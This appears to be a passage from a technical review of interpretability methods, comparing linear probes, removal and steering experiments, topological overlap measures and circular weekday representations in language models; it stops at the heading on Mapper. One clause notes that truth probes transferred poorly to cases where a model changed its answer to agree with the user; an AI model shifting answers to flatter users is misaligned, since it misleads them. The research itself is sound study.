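A probe that needs a million examples and a complicated rule is weaker evidence of organization than an equally accurate probe that needs a hundred examples and a simple rule. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure this effort as the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the representations. If the probe gives a label probability p, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits, which is 1 bit at p = 0.5 and about 0.015 bits at p = 0.99. The simpler of their two methods sends the labels in blocks.

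1. The sender transmits the first 0.1% of the labels without a probe. With 45 possible tags, each label costs log₂ 45 ≈ 5.5 bits.
2. Sender and receiver train the same probe on the labels sent so far.
3. The sender uses this probe to encode the next block, which roughly doubles the number of labels sent. They repeat steps 2 and 3 until the receiver has all the labels.

The total is small only if the probe becomes accurate early. Voita and Titov also used ELMo, with a probe that has two hidden layers.

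| Layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Kilobits, real tags | Kilobits, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors, before any context | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
| First layer with context | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |

Encoding the labels without a probe would take about 5,100 kilobits. A probe on the word vectors predicts the random tags more accurately than the real ones, but the random tags take nearly twice as many bits to encode.

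Voita and Titov also replaced all of ELMo's weights above the word vectors with random ones. On a second set of texts, the probe's part-of-speech accuracy fell only from 97.8% to 95.7%, while the code length rose from 192 to 294 kilobits. So a probe can score above 95% on untrained layers. The shorter code for the trained layers is better evidence than the higher accuracy that training organized the representation, but it doesn't show that the network uses the tags.

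### Removing the property

To test whether a model uses a property, researchers can remove the property from its representation and see whether the output changes. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues did this with BERT, another language model from 2018, in *Amnesic Probing* (2020). They fitted a linear probe to the last layer, removed the component of the representation along the directions the probe relied on, and fitted a new probe to what was left. They repeated this until no linear probe did noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. Then they measured how well BERT still predicted words. All figures are percentages.

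| Property removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Word prediction before | Word prediction after | After removing as many random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 94.0 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| Broad part of speech | 92.3 | 94.1 | 61.9 | 89.7 |

A probe can decode where phrases start, but removing that information from the representation did no harm. Removing part-of-speech information did far more damage than removing random directions. Across six properties, the correlation between probe accuracy and the damage from removal was only about 0.09.

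The result for phrase starts applies only to the last layer, and BERT may use this information in earlier layers. Removing a property can also remove others correlated with it. To check this, Elazar and colleagues added the removed labels back and retrained the word-prediction step. Accuracy recovered fully for broad parts of speech.

To test whether a current model uses a direction, researchers also *steer* the model, which means adding a multiple of the direction to the representation as the model runs. Ying and colleagues found a direction in Llama-3.3-70B that separates true from false across many kinds of statement. Steering along it slightly worsened the model's answers, whereas steering along directions specific to one kind of statement raised the model's confidence in correct answers. The model may therefore not rely on the general direction, even though it is decodable. *Legible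 Failures* (2026) describes models that failed to act on decodable information about which items in a prompt go together. Probes detected when a model had mixed up the items, and shifting the representation towards the probe's answer whenever it differed from the model's raised accuracy in all eight models tested.

### Probes on new kinds of data

If a network organizes its representation by truth, a probe trained on one kind of statement should work on others. Poulis and colleagues trained probes on plain statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and tested them on negated ones such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". From layer 4 of Llama-3.1-8B onward, the probes were nearly perfect on plain statements. But in layers 4 to 10 their AUROC on negated statements was close to 0, so they ranked nearly every false statement above the true ones. In the middle layers, the same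 kind of probe worked on both kinds of statement.

A simplified model with three coordinates shows how this can happen. The size e of the third coordinate grows from layer to layer.

| Statement | Truth, reversed by negation | Plain or negated | Truth in general |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, plain | 1 | 1 | e |
| False, plain | −1 | 1 | −e |
| True, negated | −1 | −1 | e |
| False, negated | 1 | −1 | −e |

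The maximum-margin probe for the two plain statements computes the score (first coordinate) + e × (third coordinate). It gives the true negated statement a score of −1 + e² and the false one 1 − e², so it gets both wrong when e is below 1 and both right when e is above 1. Poulis and colleagues measured a similar change. At layer 7, the direction that negation reverses explained about 38% of the truth-related variation, and the general direction explained about 10%. The two were equal at layer 12, and the general direction dominated in later layers.

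In the simplified model, a plane separates true from false statements with margin e whenever e is above 0. The probe fails because its training sample lacks negated statements. Each class always consists of two separate points, so the topology of the classes is the same when the probe fails as when it recovers.

Ying and colleagues found a similar pattern across a wider range of data. Their probes had an AUROC above 0.95 on the kind of data they were trained on and transferred well between five kinds of truth, including facts, logic and fiction. But they scored only about 0.55 on cases where the model changed its answer to agree with the user. A probe trained on all the data together did well on every kind, so there was a common hyperplane that training on one kind had not found.

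*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that probes for seven data sets had nearly perpendicular weight vectors and did not transfer. But weight vectors can differ mainly in directions along which the data hardly vary, which weakens the argument from these angles against a general truth direction. Ying and colleagues therefore weighted the angle between two probes by the variation in the test data, which amounts to correlating the probes' scores. The weighted angle predicted transfer almost perfectly (R² = 0.98), compared with 0.56 for the ordinary angle.

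Probes for other properties also lose accuracy on new data. In *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026), probes for the proficiency of language learners averaged an agreement score of 0.587 on familiar collections of texts and 0.379 on new ones, where they barely beat a simple baseline, probably because they had picked up on language and topic. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) finds that probes for the correctness of a model's answers still work when researchers train and test them on the same data set. The representations therefore still contain the information, but how they encode it changes between data sets.

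Some probes keep working when their inputs change. The probes in *Legible Failures* kept an advantage over the model's own confidence in all six models tested for this, whether the researchers changed the vocabulary, the distracting text or the amount of interference. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that transfer from plain to negated statements improved with the model's capability, from none of six topics in Llama-2-7B to all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) found that probes trained on short inputs did badly on long ones. One remedy was to use the highest-scoring part of the input, because averaging over a long text dilutes the signal from a short relevant passage. The probes also needed varied training data to be broadly reliable.

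### Same output, different organization

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) argues that even perfect performance is poor evidence of good internal organization. It compares two small networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and returns its colour, so one picture shows the network's entire behaviour, and the activations of each hidden unit also form a picture.

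The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked. Its hidden units are symmetric from early on, and changing a single weight can open the mouth or make the skull wink. Kumar and colleagues trained the second network by ordinary gradient descent to copy the finished picture, which it does almost exactly. But its hidden units form an irregular patchwork, with no symmetry until the output, and changing a weight distorts the whole skull. Kumar and colleagues call this a *fractured entangled representation*, in which separate mechanisms do work that one could do and interfere with functions that should be independent.

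"Fractured" here describes the mechanism, not whether a class set has several pieces. The representations of all skull pixels could form a single connected set even if one mechanism computed the left half of the skull and another computed the right half.

A probe trained to tell skull pixels from background would succeed near the output of both networks, because the output itself determines the answer. The networks differ in how they respond to changes in their weights. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) makes the general point that two representations can be equivalent for all observed data and still respond differently to interventions.

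It is uncertain how far this applies to large models. Kumar and colleagues compared networks for only three pictures, and they argue mainly by analogy that language models have the same problem. In one of their examples, GPT-3, a model from 2020, added up pencils, pens and erasers correctly in three trials but got chickens, ducks and geese wrong in three. They accept that such errors can vanish in larger models, but argue that the fracture may remain, in which case tests of behaviour alone cannot establish whether it is there.

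### Shortcomings that depend on shape

Suppose two classes formed solid balls far apart in representation space. Both would have the simplest possible topology, and the wide margin would make a probe easy to learn. The network could still ignore the direction between them or compute it by fractured mechanisms. On a new kind of data, the same classes could form two other balls, arranged along a different direction. Simplifying the topology of the classes would therefore not solve any of these problems.

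Shape does affect what a researcher can conclude when a probe fails. Take the disc inside a ring again, with equal numbers of points in each class, spread evenly around the centre. By symmetry, logistic regression gives both coordinates a weight of zero, so the probe does no better than guessing. Yet a later layer could still recover the class from the distance to the centre. Removal experiments miss the same information. Elazar and colleagues' procedure would find no direction to remove here, so it would leave intact a property that the network might well use. As the slit ring showed, the probe fails because of where the classes lie, not because the ring has a hole.

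## Topological measures compared with linear probes

When one class forms a disc and the other forms a ring around it, a linear probe does no better than guessing, even though the classes never touch. A measure of how much the classes overlap might do better in such cases, because it does not fit a hyperplane. The most direct comparison of the two approaches is *Certified Topological Interaction in Neural Representations*, in which Majhi measured class overlap in 111 image networks. Linear probes and other simple statistics predicted the networks' accuracy better than topology did, and adding topology to them made no difference. In a few places, though, the overlap changed in ways that the simple statistics did not detect.

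### The mixup barcode

An ordinary barcode describes one class at a time. *Mixup Barcodes* (Wagner, Arustamyan and colleagues, 2024) introduced a version that records how much each bar of class A shortens when the points of class B are added.

Suppose class A has two points on a line, at 0 and 4, and class B has one point at 2. As balls grow around A's points, they merge at radius 2. If B's point also gets a ball, A's points connect through it at radius 1. Adding B therefore shortens the bar from [0, 2] to [0, 1]. The bar's *mixup* is the length it loses, here 1, or 50% of the original bar. For loops, mixup measures how much earlier a hole in A fills when B's points also get balls.

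Mixup does not test for linear separability. If B's point moves off the line to (2, 1), the line y = 0.5 separates the classes, but A's pieces still connect through B at a radius of about 1.12, so the mixup is 0.88.

Wagner and colleagues trained five-layer networks on three classes of MNIST digits and three classes of CIFAR-10 photographs, reaching test accuracies of 99% and 76%. Mixup fell quickly during training on the digits and stayed much higher on the photographs. They take this as support for Olah's idea that entangled classes make training harder. But the comparison covers only two data sets, which differ in many other ways and can be distinguished by accuracy alone.

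A better reason to look beyond accuracy is that high accuracy can coexist with a small failure to separate the classes. In one small network with almost perfect test accuracy, a small part of one class remained inside the other. The network would probably misclassify new inputs that landed there, but few test points do, so the failure barely lowers the accuracy.

### Measuring overlap at every radius

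Kawamura, Majhi and Mitra (2026) developed a successor to the mixup barcode in *The Intersection Euler Characteristic Profile*, and Majhi used this successor. It relies on the *Euler characteristic* χ = β₀ − β₁ + β₂ − …, which is 1 for a disc, 0 for a ring and 2 for a hollow sphere. The measurement has four steps.

1. Take 200 images from each of two classes, and project their representations onto the five directions in which the representations at that layer vary most.
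2. Grow a ball of radius r around every point, and compute χ for the region where the balls of one class overlap those of the other. This equals χ for the first class's balls plus χ for the second's, minus χ for all the balls together.
3. Repeat this for 200 radii, from 0 to half the median distance between points. The area under the curve of |χ| is the raw measure.
4. Shuffle the class labels 199 times, compute the area each time, and divide the real area by the average shuffled one. The result is the normalized measure, which Majhi calls the *interaction quotient*.

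A quotient near 0 means the classes hardly overlap, while a quotient of 1 means they overlap as much as random groups of the same points would.

In the three-point example, the overlap has two pieces between radius 1 and radius 2, so χ = 2 and the area up to radius 2 is 2. The other two ways to choose which point belongs to B each give an area of 1, because the ball around an end point meets only its neighbour's ball. The average over all three labelings is 4/3, so the quotient is 1.5, which means the classes are more mixed than chance would make them.

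The shuffles also provide a *permutation test*. The p-value is the share of labelings, counting the real one, whose area is no larger than the real area. If the labels were unrelated to the positions of the points, a p-value of 0.05 or less would occur at most 5% of the time, whatever the sample size. With 199 shuffles, the lowest possible p-value is 1/200. A low p-value means only that the classes overlap less than random groups do. Pairs that passed the test had quotients ranging from 0.05 to 0.9.

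Unlike the mixup barcode, this measure treats both classes alike and extends to three or more classes. It takes 3.7 seconds to compute per pair of classes, compared with 31.7 seconds for the mixup barcode. That speed made it practical to collect 52,650 measurements across layers, training stages and pairs of classes.

### Predicting test accuracy

For the comparison with probes, Majhi trained 96 residual networks on CIFAR-10. The networks covered four depths and two widths, with and without weight decay (a penalty on large weights), and with and without augmentation (random cropping and flipping of the training images). Majhi trained each combination from three random starts, then fitted a regression to 95 networks, predicted the test accuracy of the one left out, and repeated this for every network. The table shows the share of the variance in accuracy that these predictions explained.

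| Measures in the regression | Alone | Added to the baselines |
|---|---|---|
| Normalized overlap | 0.337 | 0.985 |
| Raw overlap | 0.935 | 0.988 |
| Mixup barcode | 0.841 | 0.987 |
| Baselines | 0.987 | – |

The baselines include linear probes, measures of neural collapse and a measure of similarity between representations, but most of their predictive power comes from probe accuracy. The results for the gap between training and test accuracy follow the same pattern.

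This comparison favours the probes. Each network ends in a linear readout, so a probe on the final representation is nearly a copy of that readout, and the probe's accuracy on held-out images is nearly the test accuracy being predicted. The baselines leave only 1.3% of the variance unexplained, so adding topological measures could barely improve the fit. The topological measures also used labelled test images, so none of these regressions predicts test accuracy from the training data alone.

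Majhi therefore tried other targets, including accuracy on corrupted images and calibration error, which measures how far a network's confidence departs from its accuracy. Adding the difference between the quotient and the value predicted from simple statistics changed the explained variance by at most 0.03 for any target. The best single predictor of calibration error was a nearest-neighbour count in the deepest stage, with a rank correlation of 0.94. These results are stronger evidence against the quotient's usefulness for prediction, because these targets are not near-copies of probe accuracy.

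### When feature size looks like class overlap

The raw measure predicts accuracy much better than the normalized one because it also depends on the features' scale. If we double every coordinate in the three-point example, the area doubles from 2 to 4. The shuffled average also doubles, from 4/3 to 8/3, so the quotient is still 1.5. A linear readout can cancel the change by halving its weights, so it doesn't need features of a particular size. Feature size happened to correlate with accuracy in these 96 networks, but it is not a topological property.

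The same dependence on scale made Majhi's first study of training misleading. The study followed five ResNet-20 networks through 12 checkpoints and tested the change in overlap between consecutive checkpoints for every layer and pair of classes, 12,375 tests in all. Each was a *sign-flip test*. The images were in eight separate groups, and each group gave its own estimate of the change. If the overlap has not really changed, each estimate is as likely to be positive as negative, so the test compares the average estimate with the averages from all 2⁸ = 256 ways of flipping the signs. When all eight estimates agree in sign, the p-value is 2/256, or about 0.008.

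With the raw area, 5,633 steps were significant. These included all 1,125 tests for the first epoch (the first pass through the training data), each of which showed an increase in overlap. Yet the average quotient fell in that epoch. The tests correctly detected a rise in the raw area, but the area rose because the features had spread out. In the deepest stage, even the area computed with shuffled labels grew about twentyfold.

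Dividing the area by the largest radius removes the units. After this correction, 2,026 of the 2,707 significant steps were decreases. In the first epoch, 485 of the 687 significant changes were now decreases. Most of the clear separation occurred early in training and in the deepest stage, while the first layer hardly changed.

Majhi found a similar problem in a small transformer that learned addition modulo 97, a task on which networks can suddenly start to generalize long after memorizing the training examples. The correlation with changes in validation accuracy was −0.80 for changes in the raw area and −0.33 for changes in the scale-free version, which Majhi considers too weak to count as a finding.

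An attempt to use overlap as a training objective also failed because of scale. Majhi added a smooth penalty for points of different classes that lie close together relative to the spread within each class. In the first version, the network could lower the penalty by enlarging its features. The second version prevented this, but the network lowered the penalty by spreading out each class instead. At a moderate penalty strength, the average quotient in the last representation rose from 0.167 to 0.488 and test accuracy fell from 92.1% to 65.7%.

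Removing the units and dividing by the shuffled average can give different results, as the effect of weight decay shows. In the last stage, weight decay reduced the scale-free area in 1,743 of 2,160 tests, but the quotient rose for 32 of the 45 pairs of classes because weight decay shrank the overlap of random groups by as much as the overlap of the real classes. Weight decay still raised accuracy by 3.3 points. Augmentation raised accuracy by 5.5 points and lowered the quotient for 44 of the 45 pairs. A network can therefore become more accurate with or without better separation relative to chance, which helps explain why the quotient predicts accuracy poorly.

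### Where simple measures agree and disagree

Pairs of classes that overlap more should be easier to confuse. Majhi tested this on raw MNIST pixels by ranking the 45 digit pairs on several measures and comparing each ranking with how often a logistic classifier confused each pair.

| Measure | Rank correlation with confusion |
|---|---|
| Share of the five nearest neighbours that belong to the other class | 0.86 |
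| Interaction quotient | 0.83 |
| Error of a linear probe | 0.83 |
| Energy distance (compares distances between and within classes) | 0.77 |
| Fisher ratio (squared distance between class averages, divided by the variance within classes) | 0.74 |

The quotient was highest for 4 and 9, at 0.61, and lowest for 0 and 1, at 0.05. These results are sensible, but a nearest-neighbour count gave much the same ranking with far less computation. It also showed classes separating at similar points in training.

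The measures gave conflicting results in a vision transformer that Majhi trained from scratch on CIFAR-10. Between its sixth block and the last representation before the readout, the average quotient rose from 0.31 to 0.39, meaning that the classes' overlap across all radii grew relative to chance. Over the same layers, the share of neighbours from the wrong class fell from 0.13 to 0.09 and the Fisher ratio rose from 2.6 to 4.2. These simpler measures indicate that the classes kept separating. The quotient also rose when Majhi projected the data to three, four or six dimensions instead of five.

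It is unclear whether this matters for classification. The transformer was the least accurate of the three networks in that comparison, but it was also trained differently. A transformer pretrained on more data showed no such rise. The quotient takes more compute than a neighbour count, and the example shows that the two can diverge, but nobody has shown that a readout performs worse when they do.

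The measure can also test whether three classes overlap in the same region, which pairwise statistics cannot do. Majhi compared the quotient of each triple of classes with the highest quotient among its three pairs. The triple's quotient was no higher in 1,509 of 1,560 cases (97%). But the figure was already 83% for groups with no class structure, because the highest of three noisy numbers usually exceeds a fourth.

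In deep layers, the triple's quotient was typically 0.47 times that of its most entangled pair, compared with 0.93 to 0.97 for the unstructured groups. Chance therefore does not fully explain why three-class overlap was weaker than pairwise overlap. Two older language models, BERT and GPT-2, gave similar results. But adding three-class overlap to the pairwise quotients did not improve predictions of which classes an image network would confuse. The median change in explained variance was −0.004.

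### Separating random labels

In another experiment, Majhi trained a ResNet-20 to memorize labels assigned at random to the CIFAR-10 images. The network got 99.99% of the training labels right and scored 10%, which is chance, on test images with their true labels. Each random class is an arbitrary mixture of animals and vehicles, so nothing in the images separates it from the others. The table shows the overlap of these random classes on the training images.

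| Part of the network | Average quotient | Pairs that pass the separation test |
|---|---|---|
| First layer | 1.02 | 0 of 45 |
| Stage 1 | 1.01 | 1 of 45 |
| Stage 2 | 0.99 | 1 of 45 |
| Stage 3 (last) | 0.26 | 45 of 45 |

The network separated the random classes only in its last stage. One pair in 45 is about what a test at the 5% level would pass by chance, so there is no sign of the memorized labels in the earlier layers. In networks trained on the true labels, the classes were already partly separated in the early layers, and to some extent even in the raw pixels.

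Clear separation of the training classes is therefore not evidence that a network will classify new images correctly. The quotient avoids one weakness of probes. With enough dimensions, a probe could fit the random labels even in the early layers, where the quotient stays near 1. But testing the probe on images not used to fit it would also avoid this problem, because its accuracy in those layers should be no better than chance.

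### What the overlap measure misses

The Euler characteristic χ can be zero even where classes overlap. If two concentric rings are close enough for their balls to meet, the overlap is a ring, with χ = 1 − 1 = 0. In Majhi's example, the basic permutation test gave p = 0.005, a verdict of separation, although the rings overlap and no line separates them. Majhi therefore added a safeguard so that the test gives no verdict if χ stays at zero just beyond the radius at which the balls first meet. None of the 52,650 measurements triggered it, so this kind of cancellation seems rare in practice.

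χ can also fail to detect linking. In the Hopf link described earlier, every point of one ring is exactly 1 away from the other ring. At all radii below 0.5 the balls do not meet, so χ is zero, just as it would be for two rings far apart. The safeguard doesn't help because it covers only radii beyond first contact. A measure of overlap may therefore miss the one arrangement that certain kinds of narrow networks are known to fail on. Majhi notes that detecting entanglement without overlap would require a different kind of measure, based on linking or on the space around the classes.

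The projection to five dimensions is probably the most serious limitation. It is needed because the computation becomes impractical beyond about six dimensions, while representations often have hundreds or thousands. Projection never moves points further apart, so if the balls of two classes do not meet in the projection, they do not meet in the full space. But balls that meet in the projection may not meet in the full space. If two classes differ only along a direction that the projection discards, a probe on the full representation could separate them perfectly, while the projected classes would overlap as much as random groups. In two large ImageNet networks, projection reduced the smallest distance between points of different classes to 8% to 26% of its original value.

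The main results held when Majhi used three, four or six dimensions, which is somewhat reassuring. But these are all very small numbers, and the check cannot detect structure that every projection removes.

### Other comparisons with simple baselines

Topological features have outperformed a probe in some tests on language models, but the probe was limited to a few neurons. Jiang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *TIPS*, tried to detect ill-posed questions, such as ambiguous ones, from a model's activations. They treated the tokens (words or parts of words) of each question as a cloud of points, summarized the cloud's pieces and loops in seven numbers, and fitted a logistic regression to these numbers. Averaged over eight models, this method scored 78.6% on macro-F1, a measure of accuracy that weights both classes equally. A probe that used seven selected neurons scored 75.5%.

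The probe still did better than the topological summary on three of the eight models, including Ministral-3-14B (83.6% to 78.0%). Limiting the probe to seven neurons makes the number of inputs equal, but it removes a linear probe's main strength, which is combining thousands of coordinates. The topological summary also partly measures ordinary distance, since one of its seven numbers is the average length of the links in the cloud's minimum spanning tree, which doubles if all distances double. The result shows that a short description of the cloud is informative, but not that it is better than a full probe.

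A full linear probe is a hard baseline to beat. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, looked for signs in a model's hidden states that it was stating something false. Across three models and three data sets, logistic regression reached an AUROC of 0.952 and matched or beat twelve more complex probes. Most of the signal was a shift between the averages of the two classes, and detection fell to chance when they removed the direction of that shift. They used paired examples, which may make the signal simpler than in ordinary use.

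Other studies apply topology to a network's weights. Gogulapati (2026), in *Topological Dynamics Under Non-Stationary Supervision*, trained 15 small networks with correct labels, fixed random labels or labels reshuffled every epoch, then tried to tell from the first five epochs which kind of labels each network had received. Topological features scored 60.0%, conventional measurements such as the loss and the size of the weights scored 66.7%, and the two combined scored 60.0%. The gap between 60.0% and 66.7% is one network out of 15, so the experiment is too small to rank the two methods. It also used only five random starts, and a sign-flip test on five differences cannot give a p-value below 2/32, or about 0.06.

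Earlier reports of strong correlations should be read with similar care. *Topology and geometry of data manifold in deep learning* (2022) reports a correlation of −0.9 between a topological descriptor of a network's output and its test error, and proposes using the descriptor to predict generalization. In *On the Limitations of Fractal Dimension as a Measure of Generalization*, Tan, García-Redondo and colleagues (2024) examined a different topological measure, computed from the path that the weights take during training. They found that variation in the training settings confounded its correlation with generalization, and that the measure failed for networks with poor starting weights. Another measure, neural persistence, summarizes the topology of the weights themselves. *Addressing caveats of neural persistence with deep graph persistence* (2023) reports that it depends on the variance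 of the weights and on whether the large ones are concentrated in particular rows or columns.

Probes are also limited because their accuracy can reach a ceiling. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) compares probe accuracy with a method that groups representations by where they are dense. Once probe accuracy peaks, it can't distinguish between later layers, even though the density of the representations can continue to change. A density-based method can track those changes, though a probe's margin might track some of them too.

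The best evidence that topology adds information beyond simple geometry comes from Malhotra, Ambadkar and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology*. They fine-tuned four language models to be more helpful or harmless and compared the barcodes of their activations from one checkpoint to the next. Early in training, the barcodes for loops changed rapidly, as did the average activation, the total variance and the mean distance between points. These three statistics soon settled, but the barcodes for loops kept changing.

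Malhotra and colleagues conclude that the representations were still reorganizing in ways that the three statistics do not capture. That seems likely, but the size of a change in a barcode depends on scale, and short-lived loops can appear or disappear when individual points move slightly. The three statistics are also much coarser than a linear probe or a nearest-neighbour count, and in Majhi's experiments the neighbour count was the hardest alternative for topological measures to outperform.

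## What topology can show an interpreter that a linear readout cannot

A linear readout gives the same label to all points on one side of its hyperplane, but a later nonlinear layer may process those points differently. This gives anyone trying to understand a network a reason to examine the shape of a class, even when a probe identifies the class without error. The best-studied example is the days of the week, which several language models arrange in a circle. Experiments have confirmed that the models use this circle, but have undermined two natural conclusions about its role.

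### Seven days on a circle

If the seven days of the week sit at equal steps around a circle of radius 1, in calendar order, a linear readout can pick out every day. When each day's weight vector equals that day's position, the correct day scores 1 and the next-highest score, shared by the two adjacent days, is cos 51.4° ≈ 0.62.

The days can be assigned to the seven positions in 360 orders, not counting rotations and mirror images, and the readout has the same accuracy and margin in all of them. But the order matters for addition. In calendar order, "three days later" is a turn of about 154° from any starting day. Only 3 of the 360 orders have a fixed turn for each number of days. A network could compute such a turn by multiplying coordinates, since cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b. A linear readout cannot multiply coordinates, but nonlinear layers can approximate the products.

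Persistent homology detects the loop. Balls around the seven points touch at radius 0.43 and cover the centre at radius 1, so the loop appears as a long bar in the barcode. But the barcode does not use the labels, so it is also the same for all 360 orders. To find the order, an interpreter has to check which day lies where, for example by fitting a linear map from the representation to the two coordinates of the circle. So linear methods can find the circle too, although the accuracy of a probe for each day does not reveal it.

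### Circles in language models

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) searched for such features without choosing the concepts in advance. They used sparse autoencoders, which approximate each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. One direction cannot describe a circle, so they grouped similar directions and plotted the activations rebuilt from each group. In GPT-2, they found circles for weekdays, months and the years of the 20th century. When they ranked 1,000 groups by how hard their coordinates were to split into simpler, independent parts, the three circles came 9th, 15th and 28th.

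GPT-2 has the circles but can hardly do calendar arithmetic. On questions such as "Two days from Monday is", it got 8 of 49 right, about what guessing would give. Mistral 7B got 31 and Llama 3 8B got 29. On the equivalent questions about months, Mistral got 125 of 144 right and Llama got 143.

Engels and colleagues tested whether the two larger models use the circle. They took the activation at a word such as "Monday", moved it to another day's position on the circle, and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with an average over all the questions. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation did, so the models use that plane to identify the day.

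They also moved Mistral's activations to points inside and outside the circle. The results suggested that the model uses the angle, rather than the hole, to encode the day. A point in the hole can therefore represent the same day as the point on the circle at the same angle.

### Addition without turning the circle

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B does calendar arithmetic by ordinary addition, rather than by rotating around the circle as the geometry might suggest. Asked which month is six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February.

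They located the result of the addition in a small subspace at layer 18 and copied its contents from questions about months into plain sums of the form "a+b=". In over 60% of cases the model then output the predicted number, such as 14, or that number plus 100, and it never output a month. On a circle of 12 months, 9 and 21 are both September, but copying from questions with these two sums made the model output different numbers. The result at layer 18 is therefore not a position on the circle of months. Even when the model had answered the month question wrongly, the copied sum was correct in 63% of interventions.

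The addition involves circles with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, which suit decimal numbers. The number 14 lies at 144° on the circle with period 10 and at 288° on the circle with period 5. Feucht and colleagues traced the calculation to 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of the neurons in that part of the layer. Switching them off reduced accuracy on plain addition from 95% to 24%. A circle for the answer appeared reliably only in layers 22 to 25, after the addition.

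These findings are compatible with the earlier interventions, which changed the day in the question. A model that reads "Friday" from the circle and looks up its number would respond to that change in the same way as a model that rotates the circle. Engels and colleagues established where the models read the day, but not what they then do with it. Feucht and colleagues studied only Llama-3.1-8B, so other models may add differently.

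### Steering along a curve

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, fitted a smooth closed curve through the average activations for the seven days of the week at layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B. They then moved the activation from one day to another, either along the curve or in a straight line. The model's answer passed through the days in order when the activation followed the curve, but jumped between days that are not neighbours when it followed the straight line.

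The table gives the total distance between the outputs along each path and the outputs the model produces without steering. Lower values mean more natural outputs.

| Concept | Fitted shape | Along the curve | Straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | Closed loop | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | Closed loop | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | Open curve | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | Open curve | 5.21 | 13.49 |

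Following the curve helps by a factor of 2.6 to 3.0 in every row. Open curves benefit about as much as loops, so the advantage comes from the curvature and does not require a hole.

Ordinary geometry may explain much of the jumping. On the ideal circle, the straight line from Monday to Thursday passes within 0.22 radii of the centre, where the signal for any day is weak. Only 29% of the line is closest in angle to Tuesday or Wednesday, compared with two-thirds of the shorter arc between Monday and Thursday.

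A loop in a representation need not correspond to a cyclic concept either. Wurgaft and colleagues also trained a network to predict video of a car in a valley. The car's possible positions form a line from a wall to a goal, but the network's activations were similar at the two ends, so the fitted curve closed into a loop.

### A ring or seven clusters

A smooth curve through seven averages always passes through points between the days, whether or not the model uses those points. Engels and colleagues had some evidence that Mistral uses them. The words "very early" moved a day's activation towards the previous day, and "very late" moved it towards the next. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tested whether models use the points between days in three models, mainly Llama-3.1-8B, and concluded that the weekdays form seven separate states.

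They first steered around the ring at layer 2 instead of layer 28. The output changed in steps, slowly near each day and quickly between days. Steering at layer 28 produced a smoother change, probably because few layers remained to sharpen it. The smooth transitions that Wurgaft and colleagues saw therefore do not show that the ring is continuous.

They then looked for something the gaps between days might represent, such as time of day. Adding a clock time moved a day's activation by at most 6.3° around the ring, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. Adding irrelevant words such as "very rainy" moved it about as far. Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted time by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. An equally large move off the ring, in the direction that separates late from early times, changed it by one to two hours.

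Uncertainty was another candidate. With sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the activations moved towards the centre as the two days became equally likely, rather than along the arc between them. At an even split, their average distance from the centre was 21% to 27% smaller than when the sentence named one day with certainty. So ordinary sentences can move activations into the hole while leaving the arcs mostly empty.

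Seven tight clusters arranged in a circle, one for each day of the week, produce a long bar for a loop in the barcode, just as a continuous ring does. The bar is correct at that scale, but it does not show that the model represents anything between the days.

The result also depends on how a researcher prepares the data. Gupta and colleagues collected 49,678 web excerpts that end in a weekday and projected their activations onto the plane of the circle. Activations for the same day were scattered by 0.65 of the circle's radius, and neighbouring days were only 0.90 apart. A barcode of this cloud would probably show neither seven clear pieces nor a clear loop. They then made seven versions of each excerpt, one for each day, and subtracted the average activation of the seven from each version. This reduced the scatter to 0.23 and revealed seven clusters.

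The evidence for separate states is strong for weekdays but may not extend to other concepts. Weekdays are inherently discrete, and Gupta and colleagues suggest testing a continuous concept such as colour. They also found that the model's scores for the day names account for part, but not all, of the step pattern.

### Three topological tools

The weekday studies used principal components, linear maps and steering. An interpreter can use topological tools to look for a loop without needing a formula for the circle or labels for its points.

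| Tool | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Mapper | Activations, a function that assigns each a value, and overlapping ranges of values | A graph of clusters, linked where they share points |
| Persistent homology | Distances between activations at one layer | A barcode of pieces and holes |
| Layer tracking | Activations of the same inputs at several layers | The layers over which each piece or hole lasts |

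A finding from any of these tools is more convincing if it holds when the scale and projection change, is stronger than what shuffled data would give, and provides information that a simple measure of distance does not. To show that the network uses the structure, researchers also have to alter that structure and see whether the output changes.

### Mapper and a small network

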